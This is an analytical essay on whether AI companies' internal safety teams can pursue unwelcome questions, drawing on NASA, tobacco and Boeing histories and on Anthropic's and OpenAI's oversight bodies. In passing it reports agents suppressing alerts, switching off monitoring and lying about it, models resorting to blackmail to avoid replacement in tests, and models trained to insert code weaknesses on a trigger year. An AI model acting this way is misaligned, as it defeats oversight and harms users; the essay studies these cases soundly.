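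The most specific allegation, reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), is that OpenAI told the state's investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The first figure is OpenAI's own, so it is harder to dismiss than a claim about culture. IBTimes UK points out that it doesn't mean 80 attacks on other companies. The undisclosed incidents may have been minor or recent, but outsiders can't check that, and the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

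OpenAI says that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that since the attack it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The first point has some support. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. That makes weak monitoring less peculiar to OpenAI's culture, though it doesn't excuse it.

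No court has ruled on any of this, and a complaint presents one side's case. The lawsuit could still produce better evidence than any resignation letter, because the state can demand internal documents and witnesses would testify under oath. If the judge lets the case proceed, the public may learn which managers received which warnings before July.

### When internal teams publish bad news

Companies also publish findings that make their own models look bad. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes an experiment in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Researchers gave it emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values, the model still threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of trials.

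A month later Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers. In the main test Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, as often as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and more often than the models from OpenAI and xAI. The researchers had built the scenario so that the model had few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no case like it in real use. Anthropic could easily have made its product look better by leaving the experiment out of the system card, or by leaving its own model out of the comparison.

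This result is evidence against the strong form of the argument, that internal teams can't be relied on to ask unwelcome questions of any kind. But the theory also predicts that a company will be willing to ask questions like the one behind the blackmail test. The flaw is dramatic and could hurt paying customers, and further training might remove it without reducing sales. Publishing the result also supports Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously, and the comparison shows customers that they can't avoid the problem by switching to a competitor.

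There are also a few examples of research on slow harm to users, which is a harder test. OpenAI staff worked with the MIT Media Lab on *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025), in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, spent less time with other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation and to text or voice, but not to different amounts of use, so it may be that lonelier people chose to use it more.

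In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming tool, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others.

These two studies examine dependence and lost skills, topics that companies would be expected to avoid if the theory is right. They show that at least some teams could study such harms and publish the results, but not that any company does so routinely or changed its product afterwards. The first study had university partners who would have noticed if OpenAI had tried to suppress it. A four-week trial and a test taken soon after a lesson are also much cheaper than following users for years.

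OpenAI has continued to publish awkward findings about its models. In early October 2026 it disclosed that AI agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring. In one case GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about having done so. A month later OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. California's complaint now uses both publications against the company, the Associated Press reports. The risk that findings will be used this way makes a careful lawyer wary of starting such research at all. Courts can reduce that risk by treating prompt disclosure as a point in a company's favour.

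However many embarrassing findings a company publishes, they can't rule out suppressed ones, because the company decides what to release. In Dye's model, sellers with fairly good news disclose it, while the rest stay silent and can't be told apart from sellers who know nothing. An embarrassing paper is a good reason to think better of the people who wrote it, but a weaker reason to assume that the company isn't withholding anything worse.

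### What case reports cannot show

People who leave a company and speak about it aren't typical of its staff. Suppose that 10 of 100 safety researchers have had a study blocked, and that five of them leave, along with nine of the other 90. Then five of the 14 who leave, or 36%, have had a study blocked, compared with 10% of all the researchers. Journalists will probably widen this gap, because a manager approving an awkward study isn't news.

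Selection can also make the reported number of blocked studies too low. Those who stay may have seen as much as those who left, but keep quiet because they have shares, a mortgage or a visa that depends on the job. If only one of the five people who left in the example is willing to talk, the public hears of one blocked study when there were ten. Kokotajlo's decision to give up equity shows how much it can cost to speak freely. Outsiders therefore can't correct for selection by assuming the true number is lower than the reports suggest.

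The companies' accounts are incomplete too. Companies can't discuss an employee's conduct freely, and those facing lawsuits have further reason to say little. When they do respond, they tend to give general figures, such as Meta's 180 approved studies, that don't address the study in dispute. The strongest cases are those with a surviving document, such as the two versions of Google's paper on recommendations. When it is one person's word against a company's, as with the employee who described the blocked Gemini paper, the person's account is a good reason to ask for the document but isn't enough to establish what happened.

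All of these disputes were about questions somebody had already asked. Researchers at Google had written their papers, Meta's team had run an experiment, and researchers at OpenAI had been raising the problem of monitoring for months. These reports therefore provide little information about questions that nobody raised, which are the main worry about internal safety teams.

An anonymous survey of all current and former members of a safety team could help identify the questions they left unasked. They could say which studies they had thought of but not proposed, and why. The company wouldn't have to discuss anyone's dismissal. Staff would have to trust that their managers couldn't identify them from their answers, which would be difficult in a team of five.

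## Separate safety bodies in other industries

AI companies have had safety teams for only a few years, but other industries have decades of experience with bodies that examine the risks created by the organisations that fund them. Inquiries and lawsuits in those industries have also made public the kind of internal records that outsiders mostly lack for AI. NASA separated some of its engineers from its programmes after a fatal accident. American cigarette companies funded a research council that helped them avoid the main question about their product. Boeing employed engineers who certified its aircraft on the government's behalf.

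### NASA after the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, and all seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank at launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film and asked three times for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit. Managers never obtained them. Safety staff attended the meetings but didn't push for the pictures.

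The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA's safety staff depended on the programmes they monitored, including for funding. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that the board also found NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, and that cost and schedule were taking priority over safety.

The board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority. According to the text reprinted by Spaceflight Now, the authority would maintain the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also run the hazard reporting systems, check for itself whether each launch was ready, and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost", as NASA quotes the board. Board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters that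 "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

The power to decide what counts as an anomaly affects which questions an organisation asks. NASA had to investigate anomalies before the next flight, but not routine events. Foam had broken off on many flights, and managers had come to see this as a maintenance problem. When a large piece hit one of the boosters in October 2002, they didn't classify the strike as an anomaly, and two flights later a similar piece hit Columbia.

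NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, promised to comply fully with the recommendations, according to PBS (2003), but the agency built something looser than they called for. It first gave the authority to its chief engineer and a group of named senior engineers, then spread it among engineering, safety and medical staff at its centres. The programmes don't fund these people, but many work beside project staff every day.

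NASA also created the Engineering and Safety Center, which it announced in July 2003, before the board had finished its report. The Center is based at Langley Research Center in Virginia, and headquarters funds it. It has a small permanent staff and borrows specialists from NASA's other centres, universities and companies. Anyone at NASA can ask it to investigate a problem, and it can also choose problems itself. The programmes decide whether to take its advice. In effect, NASA split the board's idea between a group that can refuse approval and another that can ask whatever it likes.

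The shuttle's later record is weak evidence for either. The shuttle lost two crews in its first 113 flights, which include Columbia's last, and none in the next 22. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been (111/113)²², or about 68%. NASA had also redesigned the tank and begun inspecting the shuttle's heat shield in orbit.

A harsher official judgement came more than 20 years later. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner spacecraft took two astronauts to the International Space Station on a test flight NASA had planned to last 8 to 14 days. Starliner lost its ability to manoeuvre as it approached the station. The crew regained control and docked, but NASA later brought the spacecraft home empty, and the astronauts stayed in space for months.

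In 2025 NASA chartered a team to investigate Starliner's crewed flight test, and the team finished its report that November (Space & Defense, *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*). NASA summarises the causes as hardware failures, gaps in the spacecraft's qualification for flight, "leadership missteps, and cultural breakdowns". The report also found critical weaknesses in the agency's "oversight model" (Wattles, *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*). NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, warned that poor decision-making and leadership could erode the agency's safety culture. Boeing said the report would reinforce its efforts to improve the spacecraft (NASASpaceflight, 2026).

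NASA had its independently funded engineers throughout the Starliner programme, so having such people is not enough. It's harder to say whether they failed, because the published summary criticises leadership and oversight in general. Also, unlike the shuttle, Starliner was designed and owned by Boeing, which sold flights to NASA. Even engineers who are free to ask anything can't examine a design without seeing it in enough detail.

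More tellingly, NASA did not classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until February 2026, some 20 months after launch. The board that investigated the Columbia accident had wanted to take this kind of decision away from the programmes.

### The tobacco industry's research council

By the early 1950s, researchers had published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1954 the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies and John Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill persuaded the executives to support science rather than shun it, and to use it to create doubt. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

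On paper, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee had several features that reformers now recommend. The tobacco companies announced that an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry" would guide its research, as quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The committee had its own scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, and its stated mission was to support research on tobacco and health, particularly on lung cancer.

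In practice, it rarely funded work that might have revealed a link between smoking and cancer. When Little listed its research areas in 1959, heredity came first. Heredity does affect a person's risk of cancer, and a scientist with a grant to study it could be honest, competent and free to publish. That scientist would largely meet Koopman's definition of independence, which depends on whether reviewers have a stake in the result, because the bias was in the choice of which projects to fund.

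The council was useful to the companies whatever its scientists found. Hill saw that sponsoring medical research would make the industry seem committed to finding the truth and imply that the existing studies were inadequate, according to PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science*. A June 1954 memo from his firm, printed by the Los Angeles Times (1994), describes the committee as a basis for "a long-range plan of public relations". By paying for research, a company can avoid looking guilty for refusing to investigate, and can say for years that scientists are still working on the question.

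Brandt (2012) argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* that this strategy depended on deliberately creating conflicts of interest between the industry and universities. Such conflicts are usually a side effect of someone's job or investments, but the companies sought them because academics who took their money lent them credibility. On this account, avoidance was part of the council's design, rather than the result of funders gradually corrupting a sound institution.

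Internal documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson show that industry lawyers helped choose which outside research projects to fund and that scientific merit played little role, according to *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*. The industry had described its review process very differently to the public. A companion paper, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, found that lawyers also steered scientists away from particular lines of research. The documents used in both papers came from an anonymous source, Congress and a former executive. They may not be a fair sample of everything the companies wrote, but they are direct evidence of who influenced the research questions.

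The 1998 settlement between the companies and American states dissolved the council, which had existed for more than 40 years, and two other industry research bodies. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* explains that a 2006 verdict then banned the companies from re-creating these bodies in form or function.

Outsiders in 1959 couldn't read the lawyers' memos, but they could compare the committee's research areas with its mission and see that something was missing. Anyone can run the same check on the published agenda of an AI company's institute. A gap doesn't prove that the company planned it, and nothing public suggests that any AI company has set up an institute to avoid a question. But an institute that published excellent work on jobs and elections, and never studied whether people can stop using the product, would help its company's reputation in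 much the same way.

### Boeing's certifying engineers

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The fullest official account of how the MAX was certified is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records.

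The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has let manufacturers' employees do part of this work for more than 50 years because those employees know the products best. Until the 2000s, the agency appointed each of these engineers itself, and they dealt regularly with a contact there. From 2005, a new system let experienced manufacturers appoint and manage their own. Boeing eventually had about 1,500 "authorised representatives", who acted for the FAA but were paid and supervised by Boeing. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 60 representatives.

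The FAA also handed more of the work to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

That month, Boeing reported the results of a survey of its representatives. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Two senior managers of the MAX programme told the House committee that they knew of the survey, but they dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue. Congress got the results from a whistleblower. The FAA wrote to Boeing in June 2019 and March 2020 about investigations into possible undue pressure on the representatives, according to Claims Journal (2020).

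An international team of aviation authorities, which the FAA had asked to review the certification, also saw signs of undue pressure. It found that Boeing's internal procedures kept representatives from talking freely to the agency. Communication went through managers and advisers, partly to limit the number of enquiries FAA engineers received.

According to the report, one of the representatives asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble keeping the aircraft balanced, a representative asked what would happen if the software activated repeatedly. These were two of the main problems in the crashes. Colleagues largely dismissed the first concern. Boeing made small adjustments in response to the second and concluded that there was "no real requirement violation". Neither concern reached the FAA.

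Other information also stayed within Boeing. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the situation catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four representatives knew about the result. No rule specifically required them to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did.

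So Boeing's employees did ask some of the right questions, and the test pilot even had an answer. Of the four failures, this was mostly a finding that stayed on an internal drive, or one that changed too little. A body freer to choose its questions wouldn't have helped much if its members had still had to go through the same managers to reach the regulator.

The report presents one party's view, although the international review reached similar conclusions about staffing and communication. The committee accepts that not all of these omissions broke FAA rules. Boeing disputes the committee's accusation that, with a representative's agreement, it described MCAS as an addition to an older system to avoid extra scrutiny. Boeing says its team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replies that the record of that agreement limited the name to internal use.

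It's also uncertain what the FAA would have done with the warnings. The House committee describes cases where FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing, for instance over lightning protection on the 787. In a survey of the agency's aviation safety staff, 56% of respondents in its certification branch thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff took part, and unhappy people may have been more likely to respond. Even so, a regulator can come under some of the same pressures as a company's own employees.

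Congress changed the system at the end of 2020. The FAA now approves representatives itself, and the law forbids companies to interfere with their work. In 2024 an expert panel set up under that law found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not removed the opportunities for retaliation, because managers could still affect a representative's pay and ranking for layoffs.

### The three compared

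The table applies the five tests of independence to NASA's Engineering and Safety Center, the tobacco council, and Boeing's representatives during the FAA's certification of the MAX.

| Test | NASA's Center | Tobacco council | Boeing's representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets its questions? | The Center, and anyone at NASA who asks | The industry, with lawyers helping to choose projects | FAA rules, and the tasks the FAA delegated |
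| Who pays it, and who can dismiss it? | NASA headquarters | The cigarette companies | Boeing, though the FAA could remove a representative and rarely did |
| What may it see? | NASA's technical records, and less of what contractors own | Outside research, while the companies hid much of their own | Boeing's designs and test results |
| Who can block publication? | NASA, which releases many of the reports | Usually nobody, once a project had money | Boeing, whose managers also stood between them and the FAA |
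| Who must answer its findings? | Programme managers, who may reject the advice | Nobody | Boeing, and the FAA only if somebody told it |

None of the three does well on every test. Boeing's representatives had the best access and used it to spot real dangers, but they had no protected way to report them. The tobacco council's scientists could generally publish, but this did little good because the council rarely funded the research that mattered.

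Many of the awkward questions in these histories came from people with little formal independence. Engineers working on the shuttle programme asked for pictures of the wing, and Boeing's employees asked about the sensor. Boeing even chose to survey its representatives about pressure. This is weak evidence against the strong form of the argument, that internal teams can't be relied on to ask such questions. However, these people had no way to take their concerns past the first manager who disagreed.

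A direct line to someone outside that chain of management therefore looks at least as important as separate pay. One engineer who had certified aircraft under both FAA systems told The Seattle Times that under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't make decisions as the FAA would. Many engineers under the old system were also on a manufacturer's payroll, so pay alone can't explain the difference he describes. The main changes were who appointed the engineers and whom they could call. He is only one witness, but his account fits the international team's findings.

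An honest answer also threatened some businesses more than others. NASA could repair a fuel tank and carry on flying, and Boeing could have given MCAS a second sensor. Cigarette companies had no comparable fix, because preventing most of the harm meant people had to stop buying cigarettes. Economic theory predicts the most avoidance in that situation, and the tobacco industry's separate body turned out to be the worst. For an AI company, a flaw in a safeguard is closer to the fuel tank problem. Dependence among its most profitable users may be closer to the cigarette problem, depending on how much the company could reduce it without losing those users.

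### How much three histories can support

People know about these cases because something went badly wrong. Suppose the programmes pay the safety staff at 100 organisations, and five of those organisations suffer a disaster. Inquiries will find dependent safety staff in all five and will probably recommend independence. Each inquiry may be right about its own case, but nobody will have looked at the other 95, which had the same arrangement and no disaster. The inquiries also can't show how many disasters a different arrangement would have prevented. The Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors could estimate an effect because it had a comparison group, which these histories lack.

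The choice of cases matters too. Banking would have been an obvious fourth case, since government examiners work inside large banks and Anthropic has compared its outside assessors to them. Adding the sugar industry would have made tobacco look less unusual, but the two industries aren't independent examples. Sugar companies set up a research foundation in 1943, and its first scientific director, Robert Hockett, moved to the tobacco committee in 1954, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

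Three cases can still disprove the claim that a separate research body always brings out unwelcome questions. The tobacco council shows that such a body can help a company avoid them. The Boeing case shows that staff can find a danger and fail to get anyone to act on it. Like the reports from inside AI companies, though, these histories reveal little about questions that nobody raised, because inquiries start from a known disaster and look for people who saw it coming.

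Aviation data may allow a fairer test. The FAA phased in its new system over four years from 2005. If manufacturers switched at different times, researchers could compare how many design faults were later found in aircraft certified before and after each manufacturer's switch. Fewer faults under the old system, after allowing for newer aircraft being more complex, would suggest that the engineers' reporting line to the regulator had made aircraft safer.

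## Institutes, audit teams and board committees that AI companies set up themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have set up internal bodies that are partly independent of ordinary management. These bodies could have the same problem as Boeing, where engineers who noticed a danger couldn't get their concern past their managers. The people who see the models most closely generally have little power, and those with formal power learn about the models mainly from executives.

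### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute in March 2026 by combining three of its research teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what models can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research tracks its effect on jobs. The institute started with about 30 people, according to Field's Verge article *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*. Its head, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, expected that number to double every year. Even 60 people would be only about 1% of Anthropic's workforce in September.

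The alignment and interpretability teams are not among the three. According to Anthropic's *Research* page, the alignment team works on keeping models helpful, honest and harmless, and the interpretability team studies how they work internally. Broadly, the internal safety team investigates whether Claude will behave as intended, and the institute investigates what AI does to society. The Frontier Red Team is an exception, because it does testing that an internal safety team would usually do.

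The institute seems to be separate from the managers who run Anthropic's products, but it isn't separate from the company's leadership. Clark and the other six founders each have one vote in the company that holds the founders' special share, so he would be harder to dismiss than an ordinary head of research. His staff don't have that protection. He also has a very large conflict of interest. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists his holding at about 242 million shares, including some options. Even after the founders' pledge to charity, he would keep a stake worth about $4 billion at the listing price. Someone without shares would have less reason to fear bad news, but probably couldn't insist on publishing it either.

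### Reading the institute's agenda

The institute published its research agenda in May 2026, with 35 entries in four areas: the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems in everyday use, and the use of AI to do research. Several entries could lead to results unwelcome to Anthropic.

One entry is about whether AI companies could slow the spread of AI through particular industries, much as a central bank slows an economy by raising interest rates, and whether the public would benefit. If both are true, Anthropic should sometimes sell less. Another is about measuring how much a "constitution", a written statement of the values a developer wants its model to have, influences the model after release. Anthropic uses a constitution to train Claude, so finding that the influence was small would be awkward for the company.

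The entry on the loss of critical thinking concerns a slow harm that users may not notice. Economic theory predicts that a company will tend to avoid such topics, so the entry's inclusion counts in the institute's favour. The entry closest to Anthropic's conduct is a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. The drill would test how AI company leaders, boards and governments make decisions, and Anthropic's executives might do badly.

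However, none of the 35 entries mentions Claude by name, and few concern what Anthropic itself does. The agenda has nothing on these topics:

- whether launch schedules leave enough time for testing
- whether the company has kept its safety commitments
- how AI companies influence legislation
- whether charging by usage gives a company a reason to encourage unnecessary use

Clark would be in a difficult position on legislation because he ran Anthropic's public policy team for more than five years and would be examining his own work.

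Emotional dependence is also missing from the agenda, although Clark told Field in March that the institute planned to study it. He said Anthropic's researchers had studied conversations with Claude, and its tendency to persuade and flatter, but had spent less time asking individual users about their experiences. The closest entry compares AI with social media and is about what kinds of measurement could show changes in people's behaviour. The omission doesn't mean that Anthropic has dropped the topic, since its *Societal Impacts* page describes research on how AI affects people's wellbeing and relationships, including interviews with users.

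Anthropic calls the agenda "living" and invites comments on it, so an omission may be temporary. An auditor may also be better placed than an economist to check whether the company kept a commitment. But the institute exists to tell the public what Anthropic learns about AI's effects on society, and that clearly includes how the company's own commercial incentives affect its users.

### If a finding makes Anthropic look bad

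Field asked Clark what would happen if the institute's results embarrassed the company. He replied that Anthropic's founders have "similar values" about public disclosure and that the company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors pursue goals other than profit. He and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also agreed the week before that transparency was important even when it caused bad publicity.

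Clark's answer describes the attitudes of the present leaders, but it doesn't give institute researchers the right to publish. The launch statement promises that the institute will report "candidly", but contains no rule about who may stop a paper. The three outside groups in Anthropic's spring pilot had firmer protection, because their agreements stated that they could publish findings inconvenient for the company. Anthropic could give its own staff the same right in writing.

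Clark had "no concerns" about funding. He said customers buy from companies they trust, and that Anthropic sees safety research as "not a cost center but a profit center". That is a good reason to expect the budget to survive, especially since he said it while a dispute with the Pentagon was threatening the company's revenue. But if Anthropic funds research because it makes businesses trust the company, it has less reason to fund a study that makes them trust it less.

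The institute has no fixed share of computing power either. Anthropic decides each week how to allocate its computing power, based on what seems most important, except for the computing used to pre-train new models. Clark didn't expect this to cause conflicts. Weekly decisions let the company respond quickly to an urgent safety problem, but they are less suitable for a large study that needs the same resources for six months, because it would have to keep those resources through about 26 decisions in a row. If the chance of keeping them were 97% each week, and each decision were independent, the study would keep them for the full six months less than half the time.

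### What the institute has published

Anthropic publishes much of this research under the names of individual teams, so it is often hard to tell what belongs to the institute. "Scenarios for our economic future" clearly does, as it appears on the institute's part of the company website. Anthropic's *Economics* page also lists work on what robots can do and on what happens when AI agents trade on people's behalf. Another publication, by the economist Maxim Massenkoff and the independent researcher David Roodman, reviews the evidence on retraining programmes for workers.

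A week after the launch, Societal Impacts published a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI. The team must have begun it before the institute existed. A study of volunteers can uncover worries that researchers hadn't thought of, but it's a poor way to measure dependence. People who had given up Claude because they were using it too much would be unlikely to take part, and dependent users may not know they are dependent.

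The pilot with outside researchers came from the same team. Anthropic concedes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that analyses published by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions instead of those of outside researchers. People make a similar criticism of internal safety teams.

None of these titles suggests a result as awkward for Anthropic as Project Mercury was for Meta. The institute is less than a year old and studies of slow harms take time, so the absence of such a result is weak evidence about its willingness to publish one. That willingness will be easier to judge once the institute has followed users for a year or two.

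### Staff who review their colleagues' work

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which looks for ways the company's alignment methods could fail, works much closer to the models and has published some of its results. In January 2024 its researchers and their colleagues described models they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour.

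The team also reviews risk reports, such as the 2025 report on sabotage that METR assessed from outside. Some employees therefore write the argument that the models are safe enough, while others look for flaws in it.

These reviewers have excellent access and understand the technical details, but they work for Anthropic, and their colleagues wrote the report. Their job is to find faults, which counts in their favour. Murrie's forensic experts leaned towards the side they believed had hired them, so reviewers hired to argue against a company's safety case may lean towards finding problems. That could offset some of their loyalty to colleagues, though nobody has measured this in an AI company.

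A reviewer usually starts from a document that someone else planned. The sabotage report doesn't cover whether users become dependent on Claude, so even a perfect review of it wouldn't address that question. The team has more freedom when it designs its own experiments, but its remit is still alignment failures. If the team thinks a report is wrong, it can't stop a release by itself, because the company's leaders make that decision.

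### Internal audit

Internal auditors, the third line in the Three Lines Model, would check whether the company follows its own safety procedures and whether those procedures work. Because they report to the board, they can criticise the safety team as well as the managers it advises.

Suppose a company's rules require a set of tests before every important decision about a model. An auditor could pick 20 past decisions at random and ask to see the test results for each. If staff had skipped the tests 10% of the time, the auditor would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one gap. If they had skipped them 1% of the time, the chance would be about 18%. A small sample usually reveals frequent lapses but can easily miss a rare one, even if it was serious.

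Schuett thinks auditors could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. This would have been useful at Boeing. An AI researcher who thought a manager had blocked a study for commercial reasons could ask the auditor to investigate, without having to contact a journalist or leave the company.

He acknowledges that his case has limits. Audits create friction because staff must spend time collecting evidence and answering questions. Management may gradually capture the auditors, who work in the same building and rely on executives for cooperation. An audit team also depends on its members' ability, and a weak team could be worse than none if it makes directors feel safe.

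Gomez and colleagues set out the main choices in designing an audit team. A company must decide what to audit, where the auditors come from, how often they work and what they may see. It can combine its own employees with outsiders, for instance by having a permanent chief auditor hire specialists for particular tasks.

The frequency of audits matters more in AI than in a slower industry. If a company releases a major model every two months, a yearly audit might not discover a broken procedure until after six releases. Continuous checks would catch it sooner, but auditors who are present at every decision may start to feel responsible for those decisions and find them harder to criticise. Auditors also need access to enough information to check what staff tell them, but copying a model's most dangerous test results into an audit file creates another place where they could be stolen.

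No frontier AI company appears to have announced an internal audit unit dedicated to catastrophic risks. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has an internal audit department, as large listed companies usually do, but it may not examine the safety of AI models. Anthropic chose to list on Nasdaq, which, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, doesn't require companies to have an internal audit function, so its listing doesn't show whether it has one.

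An audit team could read rejected research proposals and tell the board if studies that threatened revenue had been rejected unusually often. The other bodies can't easily do this, and outsiders who count papers never see the rejected proposals. The company would first have to keep the proposals. Auditors would still miss studies that nobody had proposed, unless they also interviewed staff in confidence.

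### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, when it became an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Before major releases, the internal safety team runs tests and company leaders brief the committee on them. The committee judges whether the results are good enough, and it can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with its concerns.

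This power can give a company a reason to ask an unwelcome question. In the example of the model with a hidden flaw, the company lost $6 million on average by testing, so it preferred not to know. If a committee refused to approve the release without the test, and the delay would cost more than $6 million, the company would do better to test. But the committee would need to know that the test was possible, and to insist on it before knowing whether there was a problem.

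When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep its safety committee under the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board and can attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. This gives the committee some independence from shareholders. But OpenAI could ask to change the agreement, and one critic told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if it did so because its structure was preventing it from getting a good price on the stock market.

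The power to delay a model's release can't prevent harm the model does before then. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and a committee that only looked closely at finished models would have been too late to stop them.

Outsiders can't easily judge how the committee has used its power. OpenAI has paused work on its newest models, but the committee may have demanded the pause, or management may have decided on it and told the committee later. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October addressed their letter to the company's safety committees as well as its board members, which suggests they thought the committees might help. A yearly list of the releases the committee had examined and delayed, with its reasons, would let outsiders judge its record without revealing technical secrets.

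Directors also get their information from people who owe their positions to the chief executive, as Caputo pointed out about OpenAI's board in 2024. A committee with a few researchers of its own could check what executives say and hear from a safety researcher who disagreed with their manager.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trust's chair, Buddy Shah, works in global health.

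The trust doesn't test models or manage safety staff. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the powers in the prospectus don't let it dismiss the chief executive directly either. It could replace directors with people willing to do so, but that is too drastic for most disagreements, such as whether to fund a study of dependence.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published on an AI governance blog before Anthropic's structure became public in detail, notes that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic hadn't said how large a majority was needed. If the threshold was low and Amazon and Google held enough of the stock, a few investors might be able to overrule the trust whenever they disliked its decisions. They might never have to, since trustees could avoid using their powers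 for fear of losing them.

The blog post used the same reasoning as Grossman's model of the apple seller. Anthropic could easily have published the threshold, so its silence suggested that the threshold was embarrassing. One reader suggested instead that the trust might be strong and Anthropic might not want to frighten investors. The post's author replied that the company sometimes boasted about the trust's independence, which would be odd if it wanted to hide the trust's strength.

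Another reader thought "powerless" was a great exaggeration. He argued that an institution can have real powers within legal and political limits, like the American president, whose vetoes Congress can override. He put the chance that the trust was powerless below 5%, taking the word to mean that investors could easily stop it from doing its main job, for example by a simple majority. Someone else put it above 10%. Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "powerless", and both sides wanted Anthropic to publish more.

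In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who helped design the trust had already described the investors' power. They wrote that the majority needed to use it would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and commitment more important. This escape clause may have made investors more willing to accept the trust. Fortune reports on a paper that rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's and treats the investors' ability to end the trust as the key difference.

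Anthropic's public filing in October 2026 largely resolved the concern that Amazon and Google could together overrule its trust, because the shares they receive carry no general voting rights. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule it if the employees join them, so the people best able to limit the trust are now those whose work it oversees.

thezvi also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance instead of one for AI safety. The board has a separate safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official (the details are in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*). Narasimhan at least comes from an industry with strict rules on testing products before sale. In one respect the trust's power has made the board less independent.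 Because the trust controls most of the seats, Nasdaq rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

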